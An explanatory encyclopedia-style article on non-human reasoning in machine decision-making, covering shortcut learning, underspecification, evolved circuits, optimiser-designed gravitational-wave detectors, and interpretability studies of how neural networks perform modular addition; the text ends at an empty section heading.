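# Non-human reasoning in machine decision-making

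## What does it mean for a machine to reason unlike a person?

Non-human reasoning in machine decision-making is a computer system's use of a method that a person facing the same decision would not use. The subject covers programs that label photographs, play board games, steer vehicles and answer questions in prose. It concerns methods more than results, since a machine can reach the same decision as a person by a different method. A system's *strategy* is the method by which it gets from input to decision. An *operator* is a person who uses, supervises or answers for a machine's decisions while it works. Strategy matters to operators because, if they expect the machine to proceed as a colleague would, they will misjudge it wherever the two methods lead to different decisions.

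The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, listed "lack of human-analog sensing and thinking by the machine" among the obstacles to trust in autonomous military systems. A machine may have different sensors and data sources from its human teammates, and so work from different assumptions about the situation. With some kinds of algorithm, its "reasoning" (the quotation marks are the Board's) may also take "a strikingly different path than that of a human decision-maker". The Board named neuromorphic pattern recognition (image processing modelled on the nervous system), optimisation algorithms (which search the possible choices for the one with the best score) and deep neural networks (which learn from examples).

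The passage is two sentences long and reports no experiment, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding. Checking it requires knowing what a "path" is in a machine and how a machine can have one that nobody planned.

### A strategy without an author

A neural network is a formula, usually a very long one, that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output list a score for each thing the photograph could show. Between them stand layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the version that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described as the most popular of its day, a positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero:

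y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and y is the number the unit sends to the next layer. Once engineers have fixed the layout of the units, the weights determine everything else the network does. LeCun and colleagues compared the weights to knobs and said a typical system of that time might have hundreds of millions of them.

Training sets the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Engineers collect inputs for which they already know the right output, run them through the network, and compute the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right one. For each weight, the training program calculates how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. These rates of change together form the *gradient*, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

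Suppose a single unit has inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and a target of 1. Its output is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, which is 0.7 too low. If the loss is half the squared difference, it is 0.245. The slope for each weight is the error of −0.7 times that weight's input, which gives −0.7 for the first weight and −1.4 for the second. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from its weight changes the weights to 0.57 and 0.04. The output rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.06.

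In a network with many layers, the program finds the slopes through *backpropagation*, which uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output one layer at a time. The program repeats the cycle over many small batches of examples until the average loss stops falling. Engineers then test the network on examples left out of training.

People choose a neural network's layers, loss, training examples and rule for updating the weights, but they do not write the procedure the finished network uses to tell a dog from a wolf. LeCun and colleagues write that the layers of features "are not designed by human engineers". A *feature* is a property of the input, or a direction in the network's internal numbers, that the network uses. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) likened this to ordering a grilled cheese in a restaurant and leaving the cooking to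 the kitchen. The comparison is slightly inexact, because a cook could recite the recipe afterwards, while training leaves only a set of weights.

The same holds for language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they learn their strategies by training on large amounts of data. A model carries out billions of calculations to produce a single word, and its strategies lie somewhere within them.

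The loss in this kind of training compares outputs with targets, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if their intermediate layers compute different things. One setting might implement the method an engineer intended, while the other implements a *shortcut*, a strategy that works on the training data but fails in other cases where the intended method would succeed.

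### The same answers by different methods

Brain scientists had long faced a similar puzzle. The visual system has some method for recovering depth from two flat images, but nobody designed it, and recordings from single nerve cells had not revealed it. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) proposed that understanding such a system requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

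The top level describes what the cash register computes and why. It adds, and Marr showed that ordinary ideas about shopping allow no other operation. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These conditions define addition without reference to digits or machinery.

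The middle level holds the representation (the form in which the system writes its numbers) and the algorithm (the steps by which it transforms them). A register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the material, such as cogwheels or transistors. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register in a very different material.

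Strategy belongs to the middle level, and two machines that agree at the top level can still differ there. Suppose two devices add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One adds digit by digit, carrying where needed, and the other looks up the sum in a table of all 10,000 possible pairs. They give the same answer to every question in that range, so examining those answers can't tell them apart. But given 100 + 7, the first device adds as before, while the second has no entry for that pair.

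Marr used this kind of divergence to compare algorithms with human perception. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio had written two successive algorithms for matching the images from the left and right eye, both based on the same theory of what the system must compute. Experiments on human perception counted against the first as an account of the brain's method and favoured the second, at least roughly.

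The levels also show that the Board's three examples differ in kind. "Neuromorphic" describes a resemblance to the nervous system, often in the hardware, while "optimisation" describes a way of searching for a choice. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A brain can easily accommodate many connections, which favours methods that do many things in parallel, but this does not determine which parallel method a brain or a brain-like chip will use.

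The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. A related difficulty, which is harder to dismiss, is that any procedure contains smaller procedures, so two systems can match in outline and differ in detail. For example, two adders may both work digit by digit, but one gets each single-digit sum by counting up while the other looks it up. Whether they "use the same strategy" depends on how detailed a description one wants.

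### Four kinds of difference

The Board's "different path" could refer to a difference in evidence, representation, procedure or the pattern of errors. A system can resemble a person in some of these respects but not others, so it helps to distinguish them.

The simplest difference is in the evidence available to the person and the machine. An unmanned aircraft with a thermal camera might turn towards a warm engine while its operator, watching an ordinary video feed, sees an empty field. The turn would look inexplicable to the operator, but a pilot with the same camera might have made it. This is the Defense Science Board's point about sensors, and it doesn't require an alien way of thinking. Evidence can also differ when person and machine receive the same image, if they rely on different parts of it.

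People and machines can represent the same information in different forms. Marr's example was the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in decimal, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Each form makes some facts easy to see and others hard. A power of ten is easy to recognize in decimal but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true of a power of two. Neural networks represent things as long lists of numbers, or vectors. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe a network in which the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, so what the network has learned about one day carries over to the other without an explicit rule. Some of the features a network learns this way may have no counterpart in human thought and no name in any language.

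A machine can reach the same answer as a person by a different procedure. To add 36 and 59, schoolchildren learn to add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, uses two parallel paths. One roughly estimates the total while the other works out the last digit exactly, and the model combines them to reach 95. The answer alone does not reveal this method. The study was carried out by Anthropic itself, which acknowledges that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

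An operator is most likely to first notice that a machine reasons unlike a person when it makes a mistake few people would make. Nautilus reported an experiment in which researchers slightly altered the pixels in a photograph of a dog. A network that had correctly identified the original labelled the altered version an ostrich, though the two photographs looked nearly the same to a human eye. The researchers also found that images made to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

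An odd error may come from the machine's evidence, its representation or its procedure. But a machine can reason differently from a person without making odd errors. The adder that looks up sums in a table makes no mistakes between 0 and 99, so an operator who stays in that range can predict its answers by imagining that it carries digits. A difference in method becomes a problem for prediction when it leads to different decisions on inputs the machine will actually receive.

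### Hidden strategies and strange ones

People often call a machine's decision "inexplicable" without saying whether they cannot find out what the machine did or cannot make sense of what they found. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates these two complaints. It sets aside two other worries, that firms keep their models secret and that reading code takes training, because both also apply to many other ways of making decisions.

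Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot grasp them even with full access. They trace the difficulty to the model's mathematical properties. If a lender's score rises by five points for every year an applicant has held a job, anyone can apply that rule to a new applicant. The rule is harder to apply if the score rises for some years and falls for others, or jumps at certain values, and harder still if the effect of each year depends on several hundred other variables. Their minimum test of understanding, taken from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is *simulatability*, which means that a person can run the model in their head and predict its output on a new input.

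A *nonintuitive* model can follow a rule that is easy to state and still be baffling. Selbst and Barocas borrowed an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule could fit on an index card, but there is no sensible explanation of why fruit should predict shoes. Selbst and Barocas used "nonintuitive" for relationships that intuition cannot help us understand. They avoided "unintuitive" because, to them, it suggested a result that is surprising at first but easy to understand once explained.

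An inscrutable model needs a usable description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are. Making a network's hidden strategy visible may therefore still leave it strange. That is progress, though perhaps less than an operator hoped for. Someone who knows the breakfast rule can predict every advertisement it will trigger, but cannot tell when the link between fruit and shoes will stop holding. Conversely, a network too large for anyone to follow may contain a method that would seem ordinary if someone described it.

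Selbst and Barocas did not treat intuition as a reliable way to judge a rule. The causal explanations that make a rule seem sensible may be false, and real causes, especially of human behaviour, can be as complex as anything in a statistical model.

### Which human?

People do not have a single way of reasoning to compare a machine with, although the discussion so far and the Defense Science Board's phrase "a human decision-maker" both imply one. Even for 36 + 59, people use different methods. With a pencil, many will carry the 1. In their heads, some will add 60 and subtract 1, and a shopper who only wants to know whether they have enough money may settle for "a bit under a hundred". Most adults remember 6 × 7 rather than calculate it. A driver on the way home from work may take every turn out of habit. Given this variety, a model that combines an estimate with an exact last digit seems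 to differ more from the school method than from how people reason.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that people reason mainly by quick, intuitive analogy, and that step-by-step logic developed much later. They base this partly on how similar vectors behave in networks, which is weak evidence about people. Still, it would be a mistake to compare a network's actual workings with an idealised person who reasons in explicit steps.

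Human methods can't be observed directly either. Psychologists often have to infer them from behavior, as Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler did in a 1971 experiment that Marr describes. They showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether the two objects differed only by a rotation or by a reflection as well. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the objects, which suggested that people were gradually rotating one object in their minds. Marr noted that this interpretation was controversial.

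One advantage of human errors, for an operator, is that other people recognise them. People see faces in toast, and Nautilus pointed out that anyone can understand such a mistake because everyone has much the same visual system and could have made it too. Nobody can use that shared experience to guess which altered photograph of a dog a machine will label an ostrich.

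## Why does optimisation find solutions no person would choose?

An optimisation program scores each result with a formula called the *objective*. In network training, the objective is the loss. Engineers also use optimisation to shape antennas and lay out circuits, which they call *inverse design*. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* explains that the user provides the desired output and the machine finds a geometry that produces it.

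Like the loss, other objectives constrain the result but not the method, unless an engineer writes the method into them. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, a paper on transistor design, notes that several different structures may have the same performance figures. A person would probably choose the tidiest of these, or the one most like an earlier design, but a program that compares only scores returns whichever one its search happens to reach.

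### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network could learn to tell the animals apart, or it could learn to label grass "cow" and sand "camel". Both rules score 100%, so the loss doesn't favour either. Holding back some of the photographs for a test wouldn't show which rule the network had learned, because the cows in those photographs stand on grass too.

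On photographs of cows on beaches, the animal rule still scores 100%, but the background rule scores 0%. The change from pasture to beach is a *distribution shift*, a difference between a system's training data and the data it is used on. An operator who had seen only the earlier results would have had no warning that the background rule would fail.

A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to fix this. If the engineers add ten photographs of cows on beaches, the background rule still gets 99% of the training set right. A network could reach 100% by keeping the background rule and memorising the ten exceptions.

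*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts all possible rules into progressively smaller sets. Only some rules fit the training examples. Only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, and fewer still work on examples that differ systematically. Shortcuts are rules that work on new examples from the same source but fail on the systematically different ones.

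Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, as people typically do, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have used location this way. The choice of network design can therefore rule out some strategies that the objective would allow.

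Geirhos and colleagues also describe a more worrying case, in which a program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the program could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

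Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were smelling the paint. This story comes from a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. They also point to students who memorise a textbook and do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. People choose such solutions quite often when the test rewards it, so it is too strong to say that no person would. But a radiologist knows that X-rays are read to find disease, while the pneumonia program's objective contained only the score.

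### When several solutions tie

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on new data from the training source. Something other than the score must then determine which model it returns.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate

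growth = β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, growth is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, growth is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Early case counts cannot distinguish these two pairs of values. But running the standard equations forward gives a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once for the longer-lasting disease, and under 5% for the shorter one. In the case that D'Amour and colleagues plotted, the peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

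Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

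The copies averaged only 19.7% on the pixelated images, a fall of 56 points, much larger than the differences between them. Most of the failure must therefore come from something the copies share, such as their layout or their training images. But changing the seed produces only a few of the equally good solutions, so D'Amour and colleagues regard it as a conservative test.

Chance matters less when a bad rule scores better than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph did not show. If so, the best-scoring rule had to use it. Retraining with another seed might well change the outcome of a tie, but it would not remove this fault. In the cow example, the background rule would likewise score higher than the intended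 rule, rather than tie with it, if some photographs were so blurred that only the colour of the ground was visible.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The networks' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In two of the networks, confidence tracked accuracy almost identically on images from the four familiar types of camera, but differently on images from the unfamiliar one. A clinic that bought a new type of camera could get either behaviour, and could not use the standard test to predict which.

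### A circuit that nobody drew

In these examples engineers at least chose the layout of the network. Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, left even the layout to the search in an experiment he presented in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output steady at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells and connections that software can reconfigure.

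The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson supplied no clock or outside components. Each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson searched for a circuit with a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure modelled on natural selection. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, and he began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by combining strings, favouring those with better scores, and flipping a few bits at random.

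The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone and high for the other. The score depended only on the size of the difference between the outputs for the two tones, so this reversal didn't affect it. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the final circuit from generation 5,000. The run lasted two to three weeks, while he worked on another project.

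To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, even though none of its neighbours used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected nearby ones through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

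He also explained why a human designer would avoid such effects. Using them deliberately would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit at once. Designers instead break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at larger scales. Modules, regular layouts and a shared clock help keep a design simple enough for a person to follow. The genetic algorithm gained nothing from these practices because it only had to measure each circuit's performance.

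This freedom also made the circuit sensitive to its conditions. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that occurred during the run, but made errors when Thompson heated or cooled the chip beyond that range. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

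### Radio chips and gravitational waves

Inverse design has since been applied to harder engineering problems, such as high-frequency radio chips. Designers of these chips usually start with a familiar arrangement of metal structures and adjust its dimensions, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked without a familiar starting point, using deep-learning models that predict how an arbitrary metal shape will behave and help find one with the required response. They report that the method produces designs, including complete broadband circuits, in minutes. The method is faster and widens the choice of designs, but predicting how a shape will perform does not explain why it works.

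Other groups have built such designs. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* reports three fabricated surfaces that control electromagnetic waves. One is a frequency filter, for which the search produced a design with a bandwidth of 54%. Some inverse-designed devices are also less delicate than Thompson's circuit. In *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering says its microwave devices perform well despite small variations in manufacturing.

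Gravitational-wave detectors offer better evidence about whether people can understand machine-made designs. The best known, LIGO, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms to detect tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for new layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). Ten mirrors and beam splitters (partial mirrors that divide a beam) allow more than 100 million layouts, even without counting different lengths and reflectivities. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

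Krenn and colleagues gave Urania a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources to adjust. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so Urania could move gradually from one layout to another by changing numbers. This let it follow gradients, much as neural network training does. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

It produced 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, even after Krenn and colleagues had tuned Voyager's settings for each type of signal. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector's range grows in proportion to its sensitivity, and the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its range, so this design might observe nearly 69 times as many of these events. For supernovae, the average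 gain in sensitivity was a factor of 1.6.

These are simulated results, and the comparisons leave out thermal noise. When Krenn and colleagues calculated that noise for the simplified versions of their designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. They had to rerun the optimisation with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres.

Urania's search also found a shortcut. The simulator tested each design at 100 frequencies across the target range. When it tested fewer, the search found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the tested frequencies. Such a detector would score well but be of little use to an astronomer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that people are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting", which presumably includes catching problems like this one.

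### Do strange solutions become ordinary?

Perhaps these solutions are merely unfamiliar and will seem ordinary once someone has studied them. The detectors partly support this view. Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined feed laser light into the arms from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The arrangement looks odd, but it responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does and can use weaker lasers. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, where Voyager uses one 152-watt laser, and reads out its signal much as an earlier human proposal did. Krenn and Champion (2026) write that their programs have found setups, including these detectors, that "no human physicists could find", which seems too strong for a design that resembles existing ideas so closely.

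A solution can also seem strange because of how a program presents it. Krenn and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand the quantum-physics experiments that the program MELVIN designed, according to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*. They could understand the output of MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. Krenn also said that once his team understood one of MELVIN's solutions, they could generalise it at once.

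Researchers do not always manage to explain the exact solution that a search found. Krenn and colleagues described their neutron-star design as the least intuitive of the three they analysed in detail. They explained a simpler version instead, accepting the loss of half the original's sensitivity.

Thompson's circuit went unexplained for longer. Engineers who later probed it found that its internal activity stopped within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Yet when the input fell, the circuit responded correctly to how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. The engineers guessed that a tiny electrical charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the chip, but they couldn't confirm it. They found that the circuit reset itself in every cycle, which made it unlikely to go wrong after long use.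 That may matter more than a full explanation to an engineer deciding whether to use the circuit.

Understanding a strategy does not make it a good one. The pneumonia program's use of a metal token is easy to explain, but it is still a bad way to diagnose pneumonia. In this case, studying the program is valuable because it gives people a reason to reject it.

People who can explain one solution may still be unable to predict the next. A physicist who understands side-fed lasers will recognise them in another of Urania's designs, but may have no idea what the program will produce for a new type of signal. Klimesch, in *Computational Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, suggests that machine search has "biases distinct from those of human experts". If those biases are stable, people might learn to anticipate them, but they would need experience of many solutions. Krenn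 and colleagues have so far explained three of their 50 in detail.

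## How does a neural network add two numbers?

Researchers have a better chance of fully explaining how a network adds than of fully explaining Thompson's circuit or Urania's detectors. They already know several ways to add, so they have some idea what to look for, and a small version of the task has so few possible questions that they can test a network on all of them.

Most of this research uses *modular addition*, which wraps around at a fixed number called the *modulus*. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

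### Addition as rotation

Each hour on a clock face is 30° further round than the last, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding these angles gives 450°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 90°, the position of 3. No separate step is needed to wrap past 12, because 450° and 90° are the same position on a circle.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. It can then find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two identities taught in school trigonometry:

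cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The angle for 7 has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5, while the angle for 8 has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The identities give a combined cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a combined sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with those values is 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The network turns this angle into an answer by giving every candidate answer a score. A candidate with angle c scores cos(a + b − c), which equals 1 when the candidate is correct and is lower otherwise. In the clock example, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them instead.

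A second dial helps separate the right answer from its neighbours. Each hour on this dial is 150° further round than the last, instead of 30°. The right answer, 3, still scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives 3 a total of 2 and its neighbours 0. The numbers 1 and 5 now come closest to the right answer's score, with a total of 1 each. The *frequency* of a dial is the number of full turns it makes while counting through all the numbers, so these two dials have frequencies of 1 and 5.

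### From memory to method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a network they had trained to add with a modulus of 113. The network was a small transformer, the type behind most language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and gave each number its own input, so nothing in the data marked 8 as coming after 7. The network still arranged the numbers on circles, and it relied mainly on five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

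Circular patterns could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relied on them. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, and the loss fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. That improvement is hard to explain if the formula misdescribes how the network scores its answers.

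Early in training, the network memorised the pairs it had seen and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been growing gradually alongside the memorised answers. The jump came later, as *weight decay*, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorised.

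This resembles the two adders described earlier, one with a table of sums and one with a procedure, except that a single network went from the table to the procedure. Its accuracy on the training pairs was already perfect before the change, so an engineer watching only training accuracy would have missed the change.

### Slices of a pizza

The rotation method multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other. Transformers can do this using *attention*, a component that moves information between positions in the input and scales it by amounts that also depend on the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed at a constant value. Both learned to add with a modulus of 59 and arranged the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues argued that only the network with ordinary attention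 used rotation, which they called the "clock" method. They called the other network's method the "pizza".

The pizza method uses the midpoint between two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. On a clock, both pairs add up to 3, and the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same straight line through the centre. Each of the other sums has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

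This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. For other pairs, the scores shrink as the gap between the numbers widens, because they are multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine of half the angle between them. That factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but only 0.26 for 2 and 7.

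Rotation does not have this weakness, so Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by testing for it. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the network with fixed attention, but not in the other network. When they left the fixed-attention network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%. Extra circles help because numbers that are far apart on one may be close together on another. For example, 2 and 7 are 30° apart on the dial where each hour is 150°.

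### One circuit or two?

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts in a network that together carry out an identifiable step. If networks trained on a task this simple can develop different circuits, a language model might contain many circuits for the same job, and a researcher who explained one of them would learn little about the others.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different circuits. They trained hundreds of networks, including both of the designs that Zhong and colleagues had compared. They grouped all the neurons (a network's units) with the same frequency, rather than looking at them one at a time as earlier researchers often had, and studied the shape that each group's combined activity traced out over every pair of inputs. In both designs, the shape in the first layer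 of neurons was usually a flat disc, which is what the pizza method's midpoints produce. They also found the disc in a trained "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is good evidence about the first stage of the computation, since it covers many networks and includes an example the other group had chosen. The two designs still differed by a small but statistically significant amount. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in each of the two inputs, and found a similarity of 99% in their pizza network and 33% in their clock network. In both accounts, the network builds the final scores from cosines, so much of the evidence from Nanda and colleagues holds despite the dispute.

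Several of the same researchers had already proposed a description that covered all these networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, noted that earlier studies had found three to eight frequencies in transformers, but about half as many as the modulus in simpler networks. They argued that all of these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 8 fits both. Each frequency in a network likewise narrows down the possible answers, and one network may simply use more frequencies than another.

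### How 512 neurons produce one answer

A description in terms of circles and discs leaves out what each neuron contributes. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a network trained to add modulo 23, with a single layer of 512 neurons between input and output. After training, each neuron's incoming weights followed a cosine wave, and its outgoing weights followed another with the same frequency. In every neuron, the *phase* of the outgoing wave (how far it is shifted sideways) was twice that of the incoming wave.

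The reason for the doubling comes from trigonometry. If x and y are the angles of the two inputs and φ is the phase of the incoming wave, the neuron receives

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2 + φ)

This expression contains half the sum of the two angles, which is the direction of the midpoint in the pizza method. Squaring a cosine produces a cosine of twice the angle, so squaring the expression turns the half-sum into x + y and φ into 2φ. An outgoing phase of 2φ then cancels the shift. The result includes cos(x + y − c), the same score for candidate c as in the rotation method.

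The neurons in this network passed on positive sums and replaced negative ones with zero, rather than squaring them. When He and colleagues replaced this operation with squaring after training, the network still got every answer right. When they used cubing instead, which has no component that behaves like squaring, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing among 23 answers would achieve.

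Each neuron also adds two unwanted terms to the score, which depend on the neuron's phase. In a large network the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the unwanted terms mostly cancel when the network sums the neurons' contributions. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which many unreliable voters reach a reliable result because their errors cancel out.

Some error remains even when the phases are spread perfectly, because the network raises the scores of twice each input as well as the score of their sum. For 7 + 8 with a modulus of 23, He and colleagues' formula gives 15 a score of 10.5, 14 and 16 a score of 4.75 each, and every other number a score of −1. The actual scores are these values multiplied by a common factor. The right answer scores highest by a wide margin, but it would be odd for a person adding 7 and 8 to regard 14 and 16 as equally good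 second choices because they are twice 7 and twice 8.

The frequency each neuron ends up with depends on its random initial weights, which contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. During training, the frequency that begins strongest, with its incoming and outgoing phases best matched, outgrows the others. A different random seed would therefore give the neurons different frequencies without changing how the network adds.

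The method also appears in a network that generates images. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, used images of the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. Given images of C (2) and D (3), the network had to draw an F (5). In the simplest version of the task, where each letter had one fixed image, the network's internal activity combined the inputs in the pattern of the two trigonometric identities.

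### Numbers on a helix

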